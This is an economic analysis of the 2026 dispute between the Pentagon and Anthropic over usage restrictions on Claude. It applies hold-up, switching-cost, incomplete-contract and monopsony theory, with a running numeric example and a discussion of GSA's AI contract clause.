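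The state can sometimes keep the restricted model for most work and buy a second one for the forbidden use. If the second model recovers 15 of the 20 in value that the state loses to the restriction, the state loses only 5, ignoring the second model's price. A lead of 15 is then enough for the supplier to keep the restriction. A competitor can therefore make a red line easier to keep if it is good at the forbidden use, but makes it harder if it is good at everything else. The Pentagon didn't do this with Anthropic, presumably because of the precedent it would set.

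### The Pentagon's alternatives

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks. In late February, xAI's Grok was cleared and OpenAI reached an agreement. On the morning of 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The approvals covered networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon now had eight approved suppliers besides Anthropic, up from none four months earlier.

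The number of real substitutes for Claude grew more slowly. Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were established developers of proprietary frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Some of the eight were still finalising contracts, and the Pentagon didn't announce when their models would be available or what it would pay. But the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools.

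Michael said the War Department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the department's announcement listed preventing "AI vendor lock" as an aim. With several suppliers in place, the department could use the others while it negotiated with any one of them. Even a second-best model improves the state's terms when the state can use it during negotiations.

Open-weight models are another kind of alternative. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it. Michael called open source a new effort for the department and included it in his "diversity of supply".

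The best open models were still some months behind the strongest closed ones in late 2026, so Grogan's further claim that open models had already reached frontier performance goes too far. Grogan also says that the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions, which presumably makes them less attractive to the Pentagon. An open-weight model is therefore worth less to the state than the best closed one, but the state can count on keeping it. It matters most for uses that the developer forbids and that don't need the newest model, because the state can then go ahead without the developer's permission.

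A government could also train its own model. Grogan cites estimates of $60 million to $100 million for training GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5, sums the US government could easily afford. It would still need researchers, computing capacity and several attempts, and the finished model might arrive too late to affect the current contract. Starting from an open-weight model would be faster. For now, an in-house model is more useful to a state as protection in later negotiations than as a threat in this one.

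The buyer's weakest alternative is to do without the system. In the running example, that is worth nothing, so the developer's lead is the full 80 and the developer can easily keep a restriction costing 20.

### How far ahead was Claude?

After Anthropic sued in March, unnamed insiders told Axios's *Behind the Curtain* that Claude was vastly better for warfare than any other model and that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close. They offered no measurements, and some of Axios's sources wanted to revive the deal, which gave them a reason to stress what the Pentagon was losing.

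However, the government's behaviour gives the claim some support. On 4 March, five days after OpenAI announced its agreement, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" on contract language. A buyer with an equally good replacement would have had less reason to write that. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. Mythos reportedly had significant cyberwarfare capabilities, so Anthropic may have kept a large lead in cyberwarfare after losing much of its lead in other areas.

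By late 2026, Claude had lost its general lead, and OpenAI and Google had public models roughly as strong as Anthropic's best. General ability is an imperfect guide to how well a model will do classified military work, because the model also has to fit the systems and data already in use there. But by September, about six months after the ban, the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work off Claude. This shows that the Pentagon could manage with the replacements, though not that they were equally good.

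An earlier lead had also been short. OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that by Grogan's account matched or exceeded o1. One example can't establish how long leads usually last, but that lead was much shorter than the two years that Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was meant to run.

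### Why a lead of months is worth less than a lead of years

Suppose the figures in the running example cover a two-year contract, with the benefits spread evenly over 24 months. If the competitor never catches up, the lead is worth the full 50, which is more than the 20 the state loses from the restriction, so the red line holds. If the competitor catches up after six months, the lead is worth only 50 × 6/24 = 12.5, so a state choosing one supplier for two years would take the competitor. The lead has to last at least 24 × 20/50 = 9.6 months for the red line to hold.

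The state would accept the restriction under a shorter contract, because over the first six months the lead is worth 12.5 to it and the restriction loses it only 5. It would then switch suppliers if switching costs were low. A short lead can therefore win the developer a temporary exception to the state's rules, but the state has little reason to make that exception permanent.

Security clearance delays can also give the first developer a lead. Suppose a competitor's model is exactly as good and sells at cost, so that it would be worth 80 to the state over two years. If clearance takes 18 months, the state can use the model for only six, so the alternative is worth 20 and the first developer's lead is 60. If clearance takes three months, the alternative is worth 70 and the lead drops to 10. A restriction that costs the state 20 therefore holds if clearance takes 18 months, but not if it takes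 three.

Clearance seems to have sped up from 18 months or longer to under three months for newer companies, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Was the Only AI on the Pentagon's Classified Networks* (2026). The blog misdates the May announcement, so these figures call for some caution. If they are roughly right, the Pentagon could remove a large part of Claude's lead by approving competitors faster, without waiting for their models to improve.

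A developer can also renew its lead by releasing a better model each time the others catch up, and a series of six-month leads can be worth as much as one that lasts for years. Axios expected Anthropic's next models to make a deal more urgent for the government, particularly because of their cyber capabilities. But future leads affect the terms of a long contract only if the state believes they will happen. In February the Pentagon could judge the version of Claude it already had, but Anthropic could not guarantee that its next models would stay ahead.

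## Who gains leverage once a model is built into government work?

A state that has spent a year building one developer's model into its systems would have to spend money to switch to a competitor, and the developer has made investments that it would lose if the state left. Each can therefore try to get better terms by threatening to leave. Which side is more exposed depends on how much each has invested and how much of that investment would still be useful without the other.

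### How hold-up works

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and the owner could get the equivalent of $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere. Once the press is installed, the owner is better off accepting anything above $2,500 a day than removing it. The publisher can therefore cut the payment by almost $3,000, although the owner would not have installed the press at that price. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 for the same press, the first can take only $2,000. The amount at risk depends on what the next-best customer would pay, so an asset that a second customer values just as highly is safe, however much it cost.

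Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), described how a competitive market can turn into a bilateral monopoly after the parties sign a contract. A buyer may start with many bidders. The buyer and the winner then acquire equipment and skills that are useful only in their dealings with each other, so the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal.

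Fear of hold-up can be enough to stop a useful investment. Suppose the developer in the running example could spend 15 on a government version of its model that would be worth an extra 25 to the state, raising the total gain by 10. If the two sides bargain only after the money is spent, an equal split gives the developer 12.5 of the extra 25. It would lose 2.5, so it doesn't build the government version. The state faces the same problem if it has to spend the 15 itself on integration, because half of the benefit then goes to the developer. The usual remedies are a long contract or a merger.

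Hold-up can be hard to recognise even in hindsight. Klein and his co-authors argued that Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, exploited a ten-year contract by refusing to build plants near its customer, until General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase re-examined the case in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that no hold-up had happened.

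### What each side had invested

Much of the Pentagon's effort with Claude went into integrating it with other software. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To use another model, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also expected to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

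The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new version of Anthropic's model before approving it for operational use, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. If the Pentagon switched to another developer's model, it could reuse the test questions but would have to run the tests again.

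The habits staff develop with a model are harder to count. Operators who had used Claude for months knew which prompts worked poorly and which answers needed checking, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Very little of that knowledge helps with a different model.

According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company began making its own investments in government work in 2023. It formed partnerships with cloud providers and obtained the government's security authorisation for cloud services. It also developed Claude Gov, a set of models that handle classified information better and have stronger skills in critical languages. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

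Secure hosting was easier for Anthropic because it already worked closely with Amazon. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, a defence official said that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud networks, which provide the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google and xAI had built their models around other clouds, and moving a model from one cloud to another can undo months of work.

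A Top Secret clearance helps sell Claude to an intelligence agency but not to a bank. As long as other agencies could buy Claude Gov, Anthropic had alternative buyers, much like the second publisher in the printing example. President Trump's order of 27 February covered every federal agency, so it threatened to remove most of that second market in a day. The underlying model, which surely cost much more than the government version, kept its value because commercial customers use it too. Anthropic could therefore lose what it had spent specifically on government work without losing much of its total investment.

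Each side had some grounds for accusing the other of hold-up. Hegseth said that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". However, Anthropic's two restrictions had been in its Pentagon usage policy from the beginning. The Pentagon asked to change the terms in autumn 2025, after Anthropic had obtained its clearance and built its government models. Judged by timing, the Pentagon's demand looks more like hold-up than Anthropic's refusal does.

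The Pentagon has a stronger argument about new work, such as the planned deployment on its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, where the two sides had not yet agreed on terms. A buyer that depends on a supplier is less free to reject that supplier's terms for the next project. Senior officials said Anthropic presented 25 pages of restrictions before the talks reduced them to two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

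Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which lowered the Pentagon's switching cost and so weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Anthropic never made the most obvious hold-up threat, to leave the Pentagon without a working model, as a company trying to exploit its customer's dependence would have.

### A switching cost in the running example

If the state were starting afresh, it would gain 65 from the second developer's model. The first developer has a lead of 15, charges 35 and can't keep a restriction that costs the state 20.

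Now suppose the state has built the first model into its systems and would have to spend 25 to replace it. Switching would then give the state 65 − 25 = 40, the same as it would get from an equal split. The price therefore rises to 60, and the developer's gain rises from 15 to 40. The developer's lead is now 80 − 40 = 40, which is more than 20, so the restriction holds.

The restriction still reduces the developer's gain, from 40 to 20. The restricted model is worth 80 to the state, which can get 40 by leaving, so the state will pay at most 40.

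| Situation | State's gain from the alternative | Developer's lead | Price without the restriction | Does a restriction costing 20 hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State has not yet integrated any model | 65 | 15 | 35 | No |
| State has integrated the first model | 40 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| State has both models ready | 65 | 15 | 35 | No |
| State has removed the first model | 65 | −10 | No deal | No |

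Once the replacement is ready, the state has already spent the 25 and can't get it back by staying with the first model. Its alternative is worth 65 again, so the first model's lead returns to 15 and the restriction fails. If the state also removes the first model and would have to spend another 25 to reinstall it, the first developer can offer at most 80 − 25 = 55. That is less than the replacement's 65, so the switching cost now protects the new supplier.

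The state pays the switching cost once, but the restriction lowers the value of every contract. Over two contracts, switching brings the state 65 + 65 − 25 = 105, or 52.5 per contract, so the developer has to cut its price further to keep the customer. If the developer keeps the restriction, the most it can offer the state is 60 per contract, by selling at cost. Over n contracts the state compares 60n with 65n − 25, so beyond five contracts it does better by switching. The Pentagon wanted one rule for all its AI contracts and would presumably apply it for many years, so it had reason to accept a difficult transition that would not be worthwhile for a single two-year deal.

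### How long it took to replace Claude

Before the split, a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Estimates of the time needed varied widely. In late February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might need three months or longer to get a model that powerful back onto its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting the transition in the Iran operations would take more than a month. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement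 system could take 12 to 18 months.

Hegseth allowed six months, which would have ended on 27 August. In a memo in early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a deadline of 180 days, or 2 September. She issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April that restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported. Davies allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to the March memo, which CBS News published in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

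Some parts of the military moved quickly. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had said the corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*). But in late May the military as a whole still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). By mid-August, officials said the Pentagon had stopped all use of Anthropic's tools in Maven. If the May and August accounts are right, Maven's use of Claude ended between three and five and a half months after Hegseth's announcement.

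The figures for all classified systems are less consistent. In August, officials said that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Anthropic's government model had replaced it. But according to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% had done so and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael and the other officials may have been counting different things. Michael's figure is safer to use because he gave it later, on the record, and had no reason to understate his own progress.

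So six months was a fairly good estimate for most classified work, and 12 to 18 months was too long. The Pentagon runs much of the approval process itself, so a defence secretary can tell officials to certify a replacement first. An ordinary customer, such as a bank, can't speed up its regulator this way.

Contractors took longer. The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. In July its research laboratory gave contractors until 1 August to find every Anthropic product in their systems and until 1 September to remove them. The products were hard to find because software companies build on each other's products, and a user may not know which application depends on Claude. In August the Air Force told contractors to stand by and leave the products in place. A Pentagon official called that guidance temporary.

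### Replacing the software and retraining the people

People disagreed about timing partly because they were estimating different jobs. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Once Google was in place as a supplier, the Pentagon could integrate a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But the first integration of a supplier is much slower. Michael said in May that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he couldn't easily turn on a few other models, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

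The Pentagon probably benefited from having used Claude in a fairly simple way. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own. Each connection still had to be removed separately. A state that lets agents run whole processes would have far more to rebuild, so switching suppliers may be harder in the next dispute of this kind.

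Retraining began in early March, when the Pentagon asked 25 "power users" across five military commands to test models from several developers, including OpenAI and Google. The models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results when they adapted their prompts to each one. A senior official said there was less resistance than the Pentagon had expected, but declined to share any rankings.

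Kahn's main worry was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. After a switch, people may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. A figure like 90% doesn't measure this risk, because a system counts as finished once the new model is running, even if its users have not yet learned when to doubt it.

Replacing Claude also caused problems. In March, one official said staff were doing some of its former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the negotiations, so he had every reason to praise the replacements, but six months of new releases could quite plausibly have improved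 them.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official's complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to an inbox. A better model would not have fixed that, so at least some of the value people credit to a model comes from how well the state has connected it to their work.

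Dependence also gave Anthropic allies inside the government. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to keep an easy way to return to Claude. Such delays help a developer by making the state's threat to leave less believable. But one official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this", and most staff seem to have complied.

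Anthropic's advantage at the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was a better product, not switching costs. The agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model even though it had no old Mythos workflows to protect, since Anthropic announced the model in April, after the ban. Senior agency officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model. A presidential memorandum in June made an exception for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

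According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum also ordered the rapid onboarding of models from multiple vendors. This should make future switching cheaper, but keeping several models ready means paying for integration, testing and training several times over. The state can still save money. In the running example, having a second model ready lowers the price of the first from 60 to 35. If keeping the second ready costs 10, the state saves 15 overall, even if it never uses that model.

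### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), described how leverage can pass from a foreign investor to the state that hosts it. Before a mining company starts digging, it can go to another country, so a government that wants the mine offers generous terms. Once the mine is running at a profit, the company can't move it. By then the risk that justified the generous terms has gone and local officials have learned how the business works, so the government asks for more. Chile bought into its large American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971.

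A developer that spends money before its first sale is in a similar position. Suppose 12 of its total cost of 20 goes on clearances, hosting and a government version of the model. Before spending the 12, the developer refuses any price below 20. Afterwards it will accept anything above 8, because the 12 is gone whether or not it sells. If the state has no alternative and reopens the price, the surplus is 100 − 8 = 92, and an equal split gives a price of 54. The developer had expected 60, so the state pays 6 less, which is half of what the developer spent in advance.

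The order of events in the Anthropic case fits Vernon's account, because the Pentagon asked for new terms after Anthropic had invested. But the sunk investment probably did not prompt the demand, since Hegseth wanted the same clause from every AI supplier, including companies that had hardly begun classified work.

A nationalised mine keeps producing the same copper, but a model on a classified network falls behind as developers release better ones. The state therefore still needs the developer for the next version. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin found little evidence that foreign manufacturers steadily lose leverage the way mining companies do, and changing technology is one reason. But withholding the next version gives the developer leverage only while its models stay ahead of its competitors'.

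A government also becomes less dependent on a mining company as it learns to run the mine, but more dependent on an AI developer as it uses the model more. Most of the developer's spending that is specific to the relationship comes before the model is first used, while most of the state's builds up afterwards. The developer should therefore have the most leverage when many people rely on its model and the state has no replacement ready. Claude was in that position on the classified networks in February 2026, when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. His threat would have been much stronger if the replacements had been prepared first, but the Pentagon began testing them with its power users only after the deadline had passed.

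## Can a contract protect either side from later pressure?

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms a few months into a two-year agreement. The agreement left room for such a request because nobody can list in advance every use a military will find for a model, or describe a model that its developer has not yet trained. Economists call agreements with gaps like these incomplete contracts.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

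Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that owning an asset means holding the residual rights of control over it, which are the rights to decide everything about its use that the owner has not signed away. One of their examples is an insurance agent's client list. If the agent owns the list, the insurer can't approach those clients without the agent's consent. If the insurer owns it, an agent who leaves has to build a new one. The commission can be the same in both cases, but an agent who owns the list has a much stronger position in any later dispute.

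The same logic applies when a state thinks of a new use for a model halfway through a contract. Suppose the use is worth 20 to the state and would leave the developer worse off by 15. If the developer has the right to decide, the state must buy permission, and splitting the net gain of 5 equally gives a price of 17.5. If the state has the right, it goes ahead and pays nothing. The use happens either way, but the developer gains 2.5 in the first case and loses 15 in the second. When money can't settle the matter, as seemed true of Anthropic's two restrictions, the side with the right decides whether the use happens.

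Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), treated ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. Anyone who needs the asset must therefore share their gains with its owner. Suppose a government version of a model would cost the developer 10 and be worth an extra 25 to the state. A developer that bargains only with the state gets half of the 25, or 12.5, and builds it. If users can reach the model only through a third company's platform, the three split the 25 equally. The developer then gets about 8.3, which is less than its cost, and doesn't build it. Claude reached many classified users through Palantir's platform. Tillipman adds that in such an arrangement the developer's agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model.

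Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to this theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). Two parties who can't describe future uses may still foresee roughly what those uses would be worth to them. In principle, they could write a contract in terms of those values and fill in the descriptions later. Such a contract works only if courts enforce it strictly and the parties can't renegotiate, and neither condition is easy to meet when one party is a government.

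### Hosted models, delivered weights and the next version

A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can watch how the customer uses it, add filters and cut off access. Even if the contract gives the state broad rights, the developer has residual control in practice, because it can block a use first and the state has to complain afterward.

Once the model runs on a government network, the bargaining positions reverse. Anthropic still owned Claude, but it could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor switch the model off. It could influence the installed version only through the model's trained behaviour, including any tendency to refuse certain requests. A state that held the weights outright, as Grogan envisages, could remove even that influence by retraining the model.

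The developer owns the next version of a model no matter where the current one runs, and the Pentagon's rule about installing new models quickly does not require a developer to sell. Once a model is delivered, therefore, the state controls how that version is used, while the developer still controls future improvements.

### The "any lawful use" order

Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo was one of three that the Pentagon issued on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). His deadline for putting the term into AI contracts passed on 8 July.

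In Grossman and Hart's terms, the clause gives the state the residual right over every lawful use. While the contract lasts, the developer cannot block a new lawful use or ask for payment to allow it, though it can still refuse to renew.

Tillipman reads the memo as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If that is right, a developer that signed the clause could not then use a filter to keep its restriction. Hegseth's stated priority was speed, and the memo described moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned models.

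### The civilian procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, proposed a similar rule in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required every AI supplier to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use its system for any lawful government purpose. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's own policies. The developer could therefore no longer have threatened to withdraw a model or tighten its rules mid-contract.

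The draft was weaker than the word "irrevocable" suggests. The licence lasted only as long as the contract. GSA also stated that the ban on refusals did not require a supplier to retrain its model, so refusals that came from training might still have been allowed. And the two sides could revise the licence terms in any individual order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have negotiated them away.

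GSA narrowed the licence after industry objected. The June redraft limited it to the purposes and scope of work of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the change. GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The changes since June described in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) do not include a return to the broad licence.

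The final clause still favours the state in other ways. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that it overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June version allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. If an agency pays by use, suspension stops the supplier's income from the contract without ending it.

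The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found unclear. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the final wording leaves officials a little room to try to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts did. A vague standard gives residual control to whoever applies it, here the government.

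### Ending the contract or changing supplier

Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Under standard federal terms, the supplier recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work done, but not the profit it expected from the remaining work. A two-year contract therefore binds the supplier for the full term but not the government, which can reopen the price by threatening to leave.

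A developer can protect itself by getting some of the money early. In the running example, the price can fall from 60 to 54 if the state reopens the talks after the developer has spent 12 of its 20. If the state pays 6 at signing, it then owes 54, the same amount new talks would produce, so it gains nothing by reopening them. The developer already has the 6, so it doesn't need a court to enforce the deal.

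A developer's own right to terminate protects it less. Tillipman points out that by the time a developer exercises that right, the use it objects to has already happened. She also cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

Data and portability rights weaken the developer's threat to exploit switching costs. GSA's March draft required open formats and tools for exporting all government data, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases. Suppose a replacement is worth 65 to the state before switching costs, and such rights cut the switching cost from 25 to 10. The state's alternative rises from 40 to 55, and the price falls from 60 to 45. The developer's lead is now 25, so it can still keep a restriction that costs the state 20,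 but it could not if the switching cost fell below 5.

However, exporting data doesn't make another model respond to old prompts in the same way. The March draft also gave the government ownership of any customised model made for it, while the developer kept the base model. Hart and Moore showed that two assets that are useless apart should have one owner, because separate owners can hold each other up. A customised model that needs the developer's base model to run is a good example. Owning the customised model gives the state little protection if the developer leaves.

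Contracts with several suppliers weaken each developer's threat to leave the state without a model. The Pentagon was already planning such contracts before its break with Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes a plan Hegseth announced at SpaceX to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Under such arrangements, the state often promises each supplier very little. In October 2026, GSA expanded a civilian agreement with Anthropic that gives agencies 40% off the price of using Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The agreement has no minimum purchase, so agencies can stop buying without breaking any promise.

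### Why a state's promise is hard to enforce

A developer could ask the state to promise to respect a restriction for the length of the contract, but that leaves the problem of what happens if the state breaks the promise.

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress has consented to most contract claims, chiefly through the Tucker Act of 1887, but a supplier that wins usually gets money rather than an order that the government keep its promise. Money is poor protection for a developer that objects to how the government uses its AI. Tillipman notes that under standard contracts, the supplier typically has to keep working during a dispute. "Other transaction" agreements like Anthropic's fall outside the statute that governs those disputes, so the developer has only the remedies it negotiated.

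The sovereign acts doctrine weakens the promise further. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, but the government's railway administration then stopped carrying silk by freight, and the price fell before the silk reached him. The Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a contractor for a public and general act it had carried out as a sovereign. A law that restricted every AI model might therefore leave a developer with a worthless contract and no claim for compensation.

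Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing competitors, and Congress withdrew it in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract, even though an act of Congress had caused the breach. By then, regulators had seized two of the three banks in the case. An AI developer in a similar position might receive compensation only years after losing the business.

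A new administration may also dislike the promises it inherits. It can end contracts for convenience or rewrite the standard terms, and Congress can change the law that a contract refers to. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement guards against such changes by referring to laws and policies as they stood at signing. In Anthropic's case, the administration that signed the agreement ordered the new terms six months later. GSA's rules went through three versions in about seven months, and contracting officers may now add the final clause to existing contracts.

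The power to change the rules can hurt the state that holds it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the English crown could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament could stop it from breaking its promises to lenders. Historians still dispute how much of the increase was due to Parliament. But the same mechanism applies to suppliers, since a developer that doubts the state's word will want more money upfront or will invest less.

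### Does the state's reputation protect suppliers?

A state may keep its word because it needs suppliers repeatedly, and mistreating one would make the others wary. In the running example, the state gains 6 by reopening the price after the developer has invested. Suppose later developers then refuse to build a government version that costs 15 and is worth an extra 25. The state loses its half of the net gain, or 5, on each later contract, so it should keep its word if it expects at least two of them. Officials who expect to leave office after the next contract gain 6 and lose only 5, so they may break the promise and leave their successors to deal with the wary suppliers.

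The evidence suggests that bad contract terms alone do not drive many AI firms away. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of various sizes. Respondents saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying procedures, which Bowne counts among the largest obstacles to working with it. Google declined to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests, yet it was among the companies that agreed to classified work in 2026.

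Bowne's research predates the Anthropic dispute, but that dispute did not lead to a boycott either. The Pentagon gained eight new suppliers, and by October Anthropic was offering civilian agencies a steep discount. Other suppliers may have concluded that Anthropic was treated as it was because it refused the Pentagon's terms, and that they could avoid the same treatment by accepting them.

These signs can't show whether suppliers now trust the state less, because a wary developer can still sell the government its ordinary commercial model while avoiding spending on anything that only the government would buy. The developer would remain on the list of suppliers, and the state would never see the better version it could have had.

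Suppliers had more success against the GSA clause, where they objected to the same text at the same time. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data, and GSA limited the subcontractor requirements to companies that handle such data. An industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, told Will that parts of the final clause could still make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public-sector market. A state that wants many bidders has to take such warnings seriously, especially before anyone has signed. Concern for its reputation restrains it much less once it is in a dispute with one supplier and competitors are ready to step in.

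### Why the developer's promise is incomplete too

A developer can promise to supply updates, but it can't specify how good a model will be before training it. It may not know which tasks the new model will handle worse than the old one did, or which harmless requests it will refuse. A contract can set a delivery date and a minimum score on some tests, but a model can pass those tests and still disappoint in daily work.

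The March draft dealt with part of this problem. Before retiring an old model, suppliers had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days of access to a major new version, or 15 days for a minor one. Agencies could also run their own tests. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the final clause keeps notice, early access and testing by the buyer. These terms make it harder for a developer to force an untested model on the state, but they don't give the state enough time to replace the developer, since moving the Pentagon's classified systems off Claude took more than six months.

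Suppliers must also report certain changes to a model within seven days, including weaker safety guardrails and worse performance. Will's list does not include stricter guardrails. A new refusal would presumably have to be reported only if it made the model perform worse, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether it did.

Pressure can lead the developer to perform worse in ways that no contract can prevent. Hart and Moore argued in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) that people who feel they got less than they were entitled to may do only what the contract requires. A developer that signed under protest could assign its best engineers to other customers, or be slow to fix a fault that matters only to the government. The state would struggle to prove that either was a breach.

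A developer could still make its promise more useful by freezing its usage policy for the length of the contract. This would ease the Pentagon's worry about unexpected refusals and let the developer keep the restrictions it cares about most. Some unexpected refusals could remain, because each new model can apply the same list of prohibitions a little differently.

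## How far does the state's weight as a customer offset a refusal?

Contract terms rarely stop a government from leaving, so a developer that refuses a use has to consider what it would lose if the government left. That depends on how much of the developer's revenue comes from the government, however large the Pentagon's budget is. Losing a buyer that spends $100 million a year could bankrupt a small supplier, but it would cost a company with $50 billion in annual sales only 0.2% of its revenue.

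### Monopsony and countervailing power

Economists usually explain monopsony power with wages. Suppose a town's only hospital employs ten nurses at $40 an hour and would have to offer $42 to attract an eleventh. If it pays all nurses the same, the eleventh costs it $42 plus a $2 raise for each of the other ten, or $62 an hour. The hospital may leave the post empty even if the nurse's work would be worth $60 an hour. It keeps wages down by hiring fewer nurses, which works because nurses who want to stay in town have no other employer.

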